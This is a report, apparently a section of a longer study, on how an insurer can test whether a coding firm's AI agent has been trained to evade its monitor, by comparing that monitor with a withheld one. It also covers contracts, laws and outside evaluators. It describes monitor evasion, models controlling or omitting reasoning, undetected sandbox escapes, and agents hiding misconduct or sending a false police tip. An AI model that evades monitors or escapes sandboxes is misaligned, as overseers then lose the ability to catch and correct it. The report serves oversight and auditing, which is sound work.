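An agent is fitted to its monitor when training, selection or prompting has made that monitor miss more of the agent's misconduct than it used to. The coding firm's insurer can check for this by comparing the firm's monitor with one the insurer has withheld from the firm. The insurer also needs a version of the agent from before the suspected training, and a set of violations found without using either monitor.

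### Why the monitor's own score is no evidence

Asking the firm for its monitor's scores won't show the insurer whether the agent has been fitted to the monitor. In Zhou and Tao's October 2026 experiments, the median suspicion score was zero both in three runs with little cheating and in three with almost constant cheating.

The monitors had all passed a preliminary test on 256 old records, half of which showed cheating. Given one cheating record and one clean one, they ranked the cheating record as more suspicious 73% to 78% of the time. The probe did best, partly because the researchers had fitted it to those same records, but it then failed in every training run. Success on old records is therefore weak evidence of how a monitor will perform once an agent has trained against it.

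The training logs wouldn't have helped either. Each penalty depended on how an attempt compared with others at the same problem, so the average penalty stayed between 0.17 and 0.26 in all six runs, however much the model cheated. A pair of hidden tests for each problem did separate the runs. In the three better runs, 70% to 79% of the programs that passed the visible test also passed the hidden ones, compared with at most 3.4% in the three worse runs. These results show that both outcomes can occur with the same score, but three runs per monitor, all on one small model, are too few to show how often.

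### Finding violations without either monitor

Reading random runs is the fairest way to find violations, but it is expensive. After its training, the firm's agent commits 400 violations in 100,000 runs, so reviewers would have to read about 50,000 runs to find 200. At $20 a run, that would cost $1 million.

It is much cheaper to give the agent tasks in which software can detect the misconduct. Hidden tests expose a program that only appears to work, and OpenAI's researchers caught tampering by undoing the agent's changes to the tests. To look for leaks, the insurer could plant fake client records and check a network log that the agent can't edit. If the agent misbehaves on a tenth of such tasks, 2,000 tasks will yield 200 violations. But the agent may recognise that the tasks are artificial, and they cover only misconduct that somebody anticipated. The insurer should also include violations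 found through random checks and incident investigations, even if it can afford only a few dozen.

The search must not start from either monitor's flags. If reviewers read only the runs that the withheld monitor flagged, that monitor will appear to catch everything both before and after the training, which hides any loss of recall. Relying on what people happen to notice causes a similar problem. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every record that its employees flagged independently. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, argues that this shows little if employees catch only obvious misbehaviour.

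Reviewers also need a written rule for doubtful cases. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes an agent that disabled security alerts because a user had told it not to send Slack messages and it thought this included monitoring notifications. The insurer could reasonably call this a violation or a misunderstanding, as long as it makes the same choice for both versions of the agent.

### Comparing the two monitors

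The comparison has four steps:

1. Freeze both monitors, including their prompts and thresholds.
2. Give the earlier and current versions of the agent the same tasks, and collect verified violations from each.
3. Run both monitors on all the violations, and on some clean runs to check that their false-alarm rates have stayed about the same.
4. Work out how much recall each monitor has lost.

Suppose the insurer collects 200 violations from each version of the firm's agent.

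| | Earlier version | Current version | Change in recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Verified violations | 200 | 200 | |
| Flagged by the accessible monitor | 180 (90%) | 60 (30%) | −60 points |
| Flagged by the withheld monitor | 170 (85%) | 150 (75%) | −10 points |

The accessible monitor has lost 50 points more than the withheld one. The earlier version matters because monitors can differ in quality for innocent reasons. Someone who tested only the current agent would find the withheld monitor 45 points ahead, and the firm could reply that its monitor had always been worse. The earlier figures show that it used to be 5 points better. (The same four percentages give the transfer ratio of one sixth.)

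The insurer should also run the firm's current monitor on the old violations. If it still catches 90% of them, the agent's violations have changed. If it catches far fewer, the firm has made its monitor less sensitive, which is a different problem that is easier to fix.

Giving both versions the same tasks is difficult. OpenAI notes that changes in users, tasks and settings complicate comparisons between models in ordinary use, so it takes a fixed set of real conversations, removes identifying details, and has each model continue from the same point. For agents, another model simulates the tools' responses. An agent can tell from inconsistencies in those responses that the situation is artificial, so the simulation has to improve as agents do.

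The earlier version must also still exist. Zhou and Tao kept only the final version of each model and no record of how the raw scores changed during training, so they couldn't tell when the scores stopped being informative. An outside principal can't tell either if the operator deletes old versions.

Some evaluators are now getting this kind of access. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November 2026. The four can receive training data, monitoring systems and versions of models saved during training, depending on what an assessment needs. Apollo has a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Among other claims, it will assess whether training avoided encouraging models to subvert oversight and whether any reasoning behind subversion would be detectable. thezvi welcomes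 the agreements but says they fall short of an earlier pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators the same access as employees.

A deployer that rents its agent's model may be unable to run an old version once the developer withdraws it. The insurer can prepare by saving the records of each version's verified violations while that version is in use.

### Chance and the need for pairs

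With only 200 violations, some of the difference between the monitors will be luck. Both monitors should judge the same violations, which makes the comparison paired. For one version of the agent, let *n* be the number of violations, *b* the number that only the withheld monitor caught and *c* the number that only the accessible monitor caught. The standard error, which measures how much the difference between the two recalls would typically vary from sample to sample, is:

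standard error = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*

If the monitors' misses are unrelated, both would catch the same 45 or so violations by the current agent, so *b* is 105, *c* is 15 and the standard error is about 4.5 points. For the earlier version, both would catch the same 153 or so, and the standard error is about 3.3 points. The standard error of the change is √(4.5² + 3.3²), or about 5.6 points, and the 95% margin is about twice that. The insurer can report a change of 50 points, give or take 11.

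| Violations from each version | Margin around the difference |
|---:|---:|
| 20 | ±34 points |
| 50 | ±22 points |
| 200 | ±11 points |
| 800 | ±5 points |

Even 20 violations from each version would reveal fitting this severe. Detecting a difference of 10 points takes several hundred, which is probably too many for a small firm's insurer unless software can do the checking.

Pairing makes the margin a little smaller if the monitors tend to catch the same violations, but its main benefit is that both monitors judge equally difficult cases. Suppose two monitors each catch 90% of obvious violations and 30% of subtle ones. If one judges a set that is three quarters obvious and the other a set that is three quarters subtle, their recalls will be 75% and 45%, a 30-point difference due entirely to the choice of cases.

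The formula also assumes that the violations are independent. If a single faulty task produced 100 of the 200, the sample contains much less information than 200 independent violations would, and the insurer should count each task once. Zhou and Tao tested 128 attempts from each trained model but similarly counted each training run as one observation, because attempts by the same model share a history.

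### When both monitors lose recall

If evasion transfers completely, both monitors lose 60 points and the comparison shows no difference. The insurer can still tell that something is wrong, because it knows about the violations from other evidence, but it can't tell whether the firm's training caused the drop.

| Accessible monitor's recall | Withheld monitor's recall | What could explain it |
|---|---|---|
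| Falls | Holds steady | Fitting, or a change in evidence that only the accessible monitor reads |
| Falls | Falls about as much | Evasion that transfers, or an agent that has become harder for any monitor to read |
| Holds steady | Falls | A change in evidence that only the withheld monitor reads, or a leak that let the firm fit its agent to that monitor |
| Holds steady | Holds steady | No sign of fitting on these violations |

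An agent can become harder to monitor without being trained against a monitor. The firm may have shortened the agent's reasoning to save money, or fixed the faults that were easy to see. Moving the agent to a newer underlying model may have the largest effect, because the newest models are harder to monitor than their predecessors.

### How much harder newer models are to monitor

In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues), a forecast based partly on 25 interviews with experts. It warned that the foundations of AI oversight were likely to erode unless somebody acted. AISI published measurements that December. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

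The Chinese news article *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that AISI gave models mathematics problems to solve without writing out any working, and rated each problem by how long a strong competition student would need. It also reports that GPT-6 Astra solved problems rated at about 40 minutes, while the best model tested before it reached about six minutes. This weakens the argument that a hard task forces an agent to write down a plan, at least for mathematics.

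AISI also told models to leave certain content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones but still had trouble doing it consistently over tens of thousands of words. Because the models were explicitly instructed, the test measures their ability to omit content, not how often they do so unprompted.

Another set of tests used simulated sandboxes, isolated environments that restrict what an agent can reach. The monitor saw only the agent's actions. In the most weakly protected sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alert in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. That figure excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all its runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. A newer model from a developer that AISI did not name escaped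 undetected in 32% of its attempts. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. AISI considers monitoring still useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examined how different stages of a model's development affect two abilities that could make it harder to monitor: solving problems without a chain of thought (CoT) and controlling what the CoT contains. Models that had learned to predict text better in pretraining could do more without written reasoning, and some changes to a model's design had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control over the CoT. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but based on the two together, it expects more intelligent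 models to be harder to monitor through their CoT.

draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of the link between text prediction and unwritten reasoning, and asks every leading developer to publish its own figures, as OpenAI has. Perplexity is the standard measure of how poorly a model predicts text, and nearly every developer tries to lower it. The evidence is a correlation, so other improvements made at the same time could explain part of it. One candidate is architecture. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem*, OpenAI recently changed its models so that they can compute for longer before producing each piece of reasoning text, which may leave less of the reasoning in writing.

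A developer could cause all of these changes without using any monitor in training. If the coding firm's agent moved to a newer model in the same month as the suspected training, the insurer can't blame the firm for the whole loss of recall.

### Separating fitting from a general decline

A general decline can also produce a difference between the monitors. If the accessible monitor reads the agent's reasoning and the withheld one reads server logs, an agent that simply writes less will lower the first monitor's recall and leave the second's unchanged, which looks just like fitting. This problem comes from choosing a withheld monitor that uses different evidence, which is otherwise the best protection against transfer.

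The insurer can deal with this by running the withheld monitor twice, once with all its evidence and once with only the evidence available to the accessible monitor. Suppose its recall with the restricted evidence falls 45 points, from 80% to 35%. Then only 15 of the 60 points the accessible monitor lost are specific to it. The other 45 were lost because the agent's reasoning became less informative to both monitors. Either the firm's training taught the agent to leave things out, or the new model writes less anyway.

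To separate those two causes, the insurer needs an agent that went through the same changes without the monitor. Ideally, the developer would train a second copy from the same starting model, on the same tasks and for the same time, without using the monitor's verdicts in the reward or in any choice between versions. If the accessible monitor's recall on that copy is 80%, about 10 of the 60 points come from general decline and 50 from the use of the monitor. This extra training is affordable for a small model but very expensive for a leading one. Training results also vary by chance, as Zhou and Tao's runs show, so several copies would be better than one.

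An easier option for a deployer, such as the coding firm, is to run the unmodified model it bought on the same tasks with the same tools, and compare that model's violations with those of its own agent. This separates the effects of the firm's changes from those of the developer's work, but it can't show whether the developer had already trained the model against a similar monitor. If no such comparison is possible, the insurer has to rely on the training records.

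### Scores for monitorability and control

Published monitorability scores can help show whether a model is declining in general. *Monitoring Monitorability*, which OpenAI's researchers published in December 2025, introduced three kinds of test. An intervention test, like those of Fu and colleagues, checks whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning that a change to the question affected the answer. A process test checks whether a monitor can tell how the model reached its answer, and an outcome-property test checks whether it can tell that the result has some property, such as a deliberate flaw. The monitor was GPT-5 Thinking. The researchers combined recall and false alarms in one number:

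monitorability score = recall × (1 − false-alarm rate)

A monitor that flags everything scores zero, so an operator can't raise the score just by flagging more. The coding firm's monitor would have scored 0.88 (0.90 × 0.98) before the training and 0.30 (0.30 × 0.995) after it. A monitor that flagged half of all runs at random would score 0.25, close to that 0.30, but would send the firm's reviewers 50,000 flags a month. The score gives recall and false alarms equal weight, which suits a balanced set of test cases better than a working agent that rarely misbehaves. It is more useful for following a trend than for deciding whether a monitor is good enough.

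Before monitorability dropped with GPT-6 Astra, *Monitoring Monitorability* found that leading models were generally but not perfectly monitorable. GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought (CoT) monitoring in some tests, according to OpenAI's system card (a developer's published report on a model), which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

An outside principal can run many of these tests itself. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released most of the data sets in April, along with code for the score and a method for reducing the influence of cases dominated by chance. But an operator can also train its agent on public tests. An agent that scores well may have learned those tests, so the insurer should treat a good score as weaker evidence than a bad one.

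CoT controllability measures whether a model can change its reasoning when told to, for example by answering a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". In the March 2026 study that introduced the measure, researchers from OpenAI and several universities found that most models could rarely do it. Shivam, in *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests*, reports scores between 0.1% and about 15.4%. The Decoder reports the same minimum but a maximum of 36.1%, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and says that most models stayed below 10%. The same models could control their final answers 38% to 69% of the time. Telling a model that it was being monitored raised its control by up to four percentage points.

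By September, these low scores were out of date. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that GPT-6 Astra followed such instructions in 60.9% of cases when OpenAI tested it on reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens. GPT-5.6 Sol followed them in 16.1% of cases and GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%. These figures depend heavily on length, so they aren't comparable with GPT-5.4 Thinking's 0.3%, which OpenAI measured on longer reasoning.

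The evidence on what raises controllability is also mixed. In March, OpenAI reported that it was higher in larger models but fell with further training and longer reasoning. The Decoder reported that reinforcement learning reduced it more than tenfold. In November, OpenAI found that reinforcement learning can increase controllability. The two findings may come from different models and training methods, and an insurer shouldn't assume that either applies to a particular agent.

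A high controllability score doesn't show that anybody fitted the agent to a monitor. A low score is only weak evidence that nobody did, because an agent can learn from rewards to leave something out even if it can't do so on request. The insurer can use the score to decide how often to test an agent, but needs the two-monitor comparison to find out whether the agent has been fitted.

### What operators should report about their monitoring

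Most outsiders will never run the comparison and will depend on what operators publish. GovAI examined offline monitoring, in which a monitor reviews an agent's actions afterwards and passes suspicious ones to people. It knew of only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, that had published anything about their offline monitoring, and concluded that outsiders couldn't judge from those publications how well either system works. Both companies test their monitors on synthetic attacks, invented records of an agent doing harm. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these records, but later filters can discard some of the flags, and it doesn't report how many of the records reach a person.

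GovAI wants companies to report the share of activity that monitors cover in each type of use, the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review, the share of those that reviewers escalate, and the delay between an attack and its detection. It also wants companies to make sure that their synthetic attacks resemble real ones.

The second and third figures matter because each stage drops some of the attacks. If a monitor flags 90% of synthetic attacks, later filters keep 70% of those flags, and reviewers escalate 80% of what they see, then only about half of the attacks lead to any action. The company could still truthfully advertise a 90% detection rate.

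These figures would make monitoring much easier to judge, but they could all stay the same while an operator fitted its agent to the monitor. Synthetic attacks are fixed records, so training the agent doesn't change them. The coding firm's monitor could still catch 90% of them when it catches only 30% of the agent's own violations. GovAI's condition that the attacks resemble real ones would prevent this only if the company kept replacing the synthetic attacks with misconduct by the current agent.

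Davies and Bearman ask for a different set of indicators, covering how natural and faithful the reasoning is, how well monitors detect misconduct, and how much reading the reasoning improves monitoring. An operator could make either set far more informative by adding the recall of both an accessible monitor and a withheld one on verified violations by its current agent.

### What a clean result allows one to say

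Suppose the insurer tests a later version of the agent, after the firm has stopped using the monitor in training. On 200 new verified violations, the accessible monitor catches 88% and the withheld one 84%, down from 90% and 85% originally. The accessible monitor's catch rate has fallen one point more than the withheld monitor's, with a margin of error of about nine points either way.

The insurer can conclude from this that any fitting probably lowered the accessible monitor's recall by no more than about ten points beyond what the withheld monitor lost. If the agent commits 400 violations a month, that still allows for as many as 40 extra misses. The insurer can't conclude that the firm never trained its agent against the monitor, because such training may have failed or made the agent more honest.

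The insurer can also rule out a large loss from evasion that transfers, because both recalls held nearly steady on violations established by other evidence. This holds only for the kinds of misconduct in the sample. A kind that makes up 1% of violations has about a 13% chance of being absent from a random sample of 200, and a kind that nobody knows how to verify will always be absent. The model in Redwood Research's example, which stops admitting to a harmful goal, would also pass this test.

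The result is less certain if most of the violations came from artificial tasks. OpenAI found that models that often reason about how they are being evaluated respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what one might expect. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so tests can show which version is better even when they give the wrong rate of misbehaviour. thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, so this uncertainty may grow.

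The insurer's certificate should therefore specify the version of the agent, both monitors, the kinds of violation, how reviewers found them, and the margin of error. It should lapse when the firm retrains the agent, changes its underlying model or substantially rewrites its instructions.

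## Writing the separation into rules and checking that it is kept

A certificate covers one version of the agent, so the coding firm's insurer also needs rules for what the firm does between tests. A simple ban on training against the monitor would not cover an engineer who repairs flagged tasks or a manager who picks the version with the fewest flags. The contract has to specify which signals it restricts and which decisions those signals may not influence. Each clause also needs evidence that someone outside the firm can check.

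### Six clauses for a contract

| Clause | What it requires | Evidence of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Signals | Nothing the withheld monitor produces may influence the agent's rewards, training data, instructions or choice of version. The firm declares any such use of its own monitor | The exact text each grader received, the reward formulas, the data filters, and the flag counts of rejected versions |
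| Access | Only named people see the withheld monitor's results, and none of them shapes the agent | Access logs, compared with the list of people who changed the agent |
| Records | The firm keeps old versions of the agent and its own monitor, with their settings | The inspector picks an old version at random and the firm gets it running |
| Inspection | Someone the firm neither chose nor pays decides what to examine and whom to interview | The inspector's own list of requests, with every refusal and the reason for it |
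| Disclosure | The firm reports leaks within a fixed time, and new uses of its own monitor before they begin | Dated reports, compared with the results of automatic scans |
| Breach | The contract fixes the consequences in advance | Records of the suspension, the repair and the new test |

The signals clause might read: "The operator shall not use the withheld monitor's output, or anything derived from it, to reward, select, filter, instruct or otherwise shape the agent." But the insurer sends the firm descriptions of its worst violations, drawn from the monitor's output, so that the firm can repair them. On its own, the clause would make such a repair, such as fixing a data leak, a breach of contract. The contract therefore needs an exception for written descriptions of faults, and the firm should log what it changed in response to each one.

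The rule for the firm's own monitor should be less strict, because training on a strong monitor sometimes makes an agent more honest. The firm could use this monitor however it likes if it declares each use in advance and accepts a new comparison of the two monitors afterwards. The insurer would then at least know when a low flag count from the firm's monitor is weak evidence.

The firm should keep its records for as long as customers can bring claims, because some harm is discovered late. Storing every practice run could be too expensive, but a random sample of grader inputs from each training environment would be enough for most checks, as long as the inspector draws the sample. A firm that rents its agent's model can't store the model, but it can keep its instructions, settings and records of verified violations.

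Such a firm can't vouch for the model's developer either. It can promise that its own changes followed the rules and pass on what the developer has declared about the rest.

### What developers have declared

OpenAI declares in its model card for gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025, that it put no direct optimisation pressure on their chain of thought (CoT). This is close to the signals clause, but it is limited to direct pressure and so omits several routes that an auditor has to check, such as filtered examples and habits that spread from graded answers. The declaration also covers only OpenAI's own training, so if the coding firm trained the model further, its insurer would need a second declaration from the firm.

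In September 2026, OpenAI made the more specific claim that its graders do not see the models' reasoning. The claim appeared in a statement on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. An inspector can test the claim by reading what the graders receive, and someone should, because OpenAI had earlier graded reasoning by accident. It doesn't cover monitors that read an agent's actions, so the insurer would have to ask about those separately.

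The Frontier Model Forum's norms of January 2026 apply to the whole industry, but a developer could hardly break them. They advise developers to avoid training the chain of thought to "look nice", and to prefer designs that need written reasoning for long chains of thought. Both recommendations begin with "all else equal", and the brief adds that other considerations may override them. These qualifications fairly reflect the uncertain evidence, but they let a developer train against a monitor, cite some benefit and still claim to follow the norms.

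A contract can keep this flexibility without making the promise meaningless. The developer could reserve the right to grade reasoning for a stated purpose if it discloses this before training starts and lets an outsider measure the effect.

### Proposals for outside review

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) would have outsiders review a company's evidence about monitorability roughly every six months. The reviewers would see the unredacted results, run their own experiments and publish their findings. The review would include internal models at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, so a company couldn't limit the review to the models it chose to release.

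Redwood also wants companies to report "opaque serial depth", roughly the number of steps, each depending on the one before, that a model can compute without writing anything down. An outsider could check the figure by interviewing employees and giving them a way to report false claims, without seeing the model's design. Companies would also publish a policy on how they trade performance against monitorability.

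When both monitors lose recall, independent figures on the underlying model would help the coding firm's insurer judge how much of the drop the firm's own training caused. But a developer could follow the proposal and still train against its own monitors, as long as it reported the effects.

Apollo Research's idea of a training-run assessment comes closer to the inspection clause. An outside party would examine how a model developed during training, including its saved versions, practice runs, reward signals and fine-tuning examples. The assessment would also cover how the developer responded to warning signs, which could reveal whether it fixed the cause of a problem or only stopped it from being flagged.

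Apollo's pilot at OpenAI applies part of this idea. Apollo will assess four claims: that training gave models no incentive to subvert oversight, that strong tests don't provoke subversion, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that any reasoning behind it would be detectable. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo will receive results from reinforcement learning runs, including the available reasoning and rewards. Apollo could use these to check whether reasoning that hid misconduct earned more reward.

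But subversion is only one kind of misconduct. The coding firm's agent could skip tests and hide this without trying to weaken anyone's oversight, and all four claims might still be true of it. An insurer reusing Apollo's scheme would have to replace "subversion" with the violations its policy covers.

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes AI Assurance Levels, which rate how much confidence an audit can support. They range from time-limited audits of a system to continuous verification designed to withstand deception by the company. The levels would stop a firm from presenting a brief audit as proof of constant compliance. A yearly test of the coding firm's agent, for example, would support much less confidence than regular checks of its graders' inputs.

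Delaney and colleagues tie the choice between voluntary agreements, national rules and international treaties to the size of the monitorability tax. If the tax is low, companies may keep their models monitorable voluntarily, but if it is high, governments may have to force them to. Since nobody knows how large the tax will become, Delaney and colleagues want governments to start building the means of verification now.

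The legal argument for such rules is that somebody must be accountable for what agents do. In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that AI that nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that developers shouldn't gain capability at the expense of scrutiny. They open with incidents from 2026, including one in which Anthropic's agents sent a false tip to a real police department. In a case like that, an operator that has trained its agents' reasoning to look harmless may have destroyed the best evidence.

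The insurer could write a policy that lets it assume the explanation less favourable to the firm if an accident happens and the firm's own undeclared training removed the evidence of its cause. The firm would then gain nothing by making its agent's reasoning uninformative.

### What the laws cover

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require frontier developers, the companies that train the most advanced models, to report certain safety incidents. LaRoche (2026) explains in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that the largest, those with annual revenue above $500 million, also have to publish frameworks describing their safety standards. Illinois also requires a yearly independent audit. But LaRoche points out that the laws don't specify what investigation should follow an incident or what evidence a developer has to keep.

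These laws leave most of the choices to developers. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) says California trusts companies to design their own safety practices but gives government bodies the power to verify their claims. A rule against training on a withheld monitor would therefore matter under SB 53 mainly if a developer put it in its own framework. As passed in 2025, SB 53 forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their frameworks, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A laboratory that accidentally graded its model's reasoning during training and honestly denied it could probably rely on that exception.

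SB 53 requires developers to report incidents in which a model deceives them to subvert their controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. This definition fits an agent that hides on its own initiative much better than one that learned to hide through the developer's training, especially if the developer wanted fewer flags and the people misled were customers or regulators.

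The EU AI Act takes a similar approach to the most capable general-purpose models. Their providers must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Providers that sign the accompanying code of practice write their own safety frameworks and report on each model to the EU's AI Office. Neither the Act nor the code appears to contain a specific rule on training against a monitor or on who chooses the monitor, although the AI Office could raise both questions under the general duty to reduce risk.

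The Act also requires record-keeping for systems it classes as high-risk, which could include the bank's agents if they judge whether people are creditworthy. Logs of the agents' actions would help an inspector look for missed violations, but they wouldn't show what a grader read during training.

Few of these duties apply to a business like the coding firm, because the American laws cover the companies that train frontier models. The firm's customers and insurer will have to rely on contracts.

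The state laws may not last either. Wiblin writes in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill that would bar states from requiring AI companies to publish safety plans, obtain independent evaluations or report incidents. He expects the bill to undo most of the flagship laws in California, Illinois and New York. An insurer should therefore write the duties out in full instead of requiring the firm to comply with a named statute.

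Other plans would strengthen outside checks. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would have the government license independent verification organisations to test whether companies meet safety criteria. California's governor has signed two bills based on the same idea, one of which creates a state register of AI auditors (CNBC, 2026). The criteria will determine whether these organisations check if companies train their AI agents against monitors.

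Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also supports mandatory audits in an essay of 30 November. According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, he wants companies to give sensitive material to evaluators or regulators, but not necessarily to publish it. This arrangement would suit figures such as the total amount of training, which OpenAI keeps secret.

California is also testing existing law. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026, claiming that 80 incidents showed a loss of control. The case could reveal records that OpenAI has no duty to publish, but a lawsuit is a slow way to inspect an agent that may change every week.

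### Evaluators inside the laboratories

For now, the most detailed inspections depend on what developers agree to. In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company, with access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Later that month, President Trump presented leading AI companies with a voluntary one-page accord that encourages them to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. CNBC describes the accord as the closest thing the industry has to a set of standards, but it does not specify how much evaluators may see or who will pay them.

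OpenAI's agreements of 16 November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire were the first detailed answer, and many safety researchers found them disappointing. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that the assessors had narrow scopes and no access to the company's internal chat. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

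Interviews matter for checking the separation because many of the ways a monitor's results can influence an agent's training leave few traces. A manager who quietly prefers versions of the agent with fewer flags might never write the reason down, but a colleague could mention it. Under OpenAI's terms, Apollo can publish what it learns in an interview only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. thezvi notes that if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

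Apollo did secure some useful protections. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information from its reports, but can't ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says Apollo may also publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers can tell a clean finding from a question it wasn't allowed to investigate. The coding firm's insurer should insist on the same right for its inspector.

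METR's assessment will cover misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. In October, METR proposed that evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's when studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope is narrower than METR's proposal, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but OpenAI wrote the footnote itself. METR and OpenAI also recently tested OpenAI's monitors together and have a preliminary agreement on a broader monitor assessment, but they haven't settled its scope.

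Time can limit an inspection as much as access does. When two METR employees and another researcher investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on the software company Hugging Face, they had six days on site in total. They had so much material that they relied on AI agents to analyse much of it, and one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, said those agents' output was often wrong or lacked key details. An inspector with six days could read the grader inputs from a few hundred practice runs, but would struggle to reconstruct a year of choices between versions.

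As thezvi points out, none of the four assessments will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Finding out whether OpenAI keeps its graders from seeing models' reasoning would require such a check. Apollo may find some of the evidence while studying training incentives, but only for the models and periods OpenAI has agreed to include.

### The three dismissals

About six weeks before the agreements, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak led the paper on chain-of-thought monitorability that argued for protecting readable reasoning. Both link their dismissals to their contacts with outside evaluators, and OpenAI disputes this.

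Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that he denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property.

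OpenAI said that all three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement included in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described. It denied that the decision had anything to do with raising safety concerns and repeated its commitment to outside assessors. thezvi notes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that the company didn't say whether it had told the researchers what the further breach was.

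OpenAI hasn't published the evidence, so outsiders can't tell who is right. A company has legitimate reasons to stop employees from passing secrets to anyone, including evaluators. But the uncertainty could harm inspections. Balesni says former colleagues are afraid to speak to outside groups. An employee who has noticed a monitor's scores leaking into training may decide it's safer to keep quiet.

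A contract can reduce that fear without letting employees share everything. It could list the kinds of information that staff may always give the inspector, such as reward formulas, grader inputs and the reasons for choosing a version. It could also require the firm, if it dismisses someone who has dealt with the inspector, to give its reasons in writing to an independent reviewer, who could examine the evidence in confidence. The firm could still dismiss people for real misconduct, and the insurer would learn whether the reviewer found the reasons credible.

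### Who pays the evaluators

In the Gujarat trial, auditors became much more honest when the plants no longer chose and paid them. Anthropic, by contrast, directly pays its first embedded evaluator, the consulting company Accenture. The two companies have also run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the laboratories they assess.

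Anthropic says it is paying because the work is urgent and there is no settled way to fund it. In the long term it wants the money to come from pooled or government sources. That would remove much of the conflict of interest. Until then, an unfavourable report could cost Accenture more than its evaluation fees.

METR relies on donors instead. In August it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. Even so, it has fewer than 50 full-time employees. Donations can keep an evaluator financially independent of the companies it assesses, but they are unlikely to pay for regular inspections of every business that runs agents.

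Goodfire's findings at OpenAI will go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve the models. thezvi thinks this looks much like contract work. The work may be valuable, but an insurer shouldn't count it as an inspection. It could even become another way for findings to enter training, if OpenAI uses them to decide which behaviour to reward.

Evaluators can have conflicts of interest other than fees. Hot Air claims that the organisations likely to audit AI companies depend on funding from Anthropic's circle and personal ties to it. Such ties don't prove that anyone has softened a finding, but a contract can require evaluators to disclose grants and close relationships as well as payments. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for disclosing conflicts and cooling-off periods, so developers apparently see the need too.

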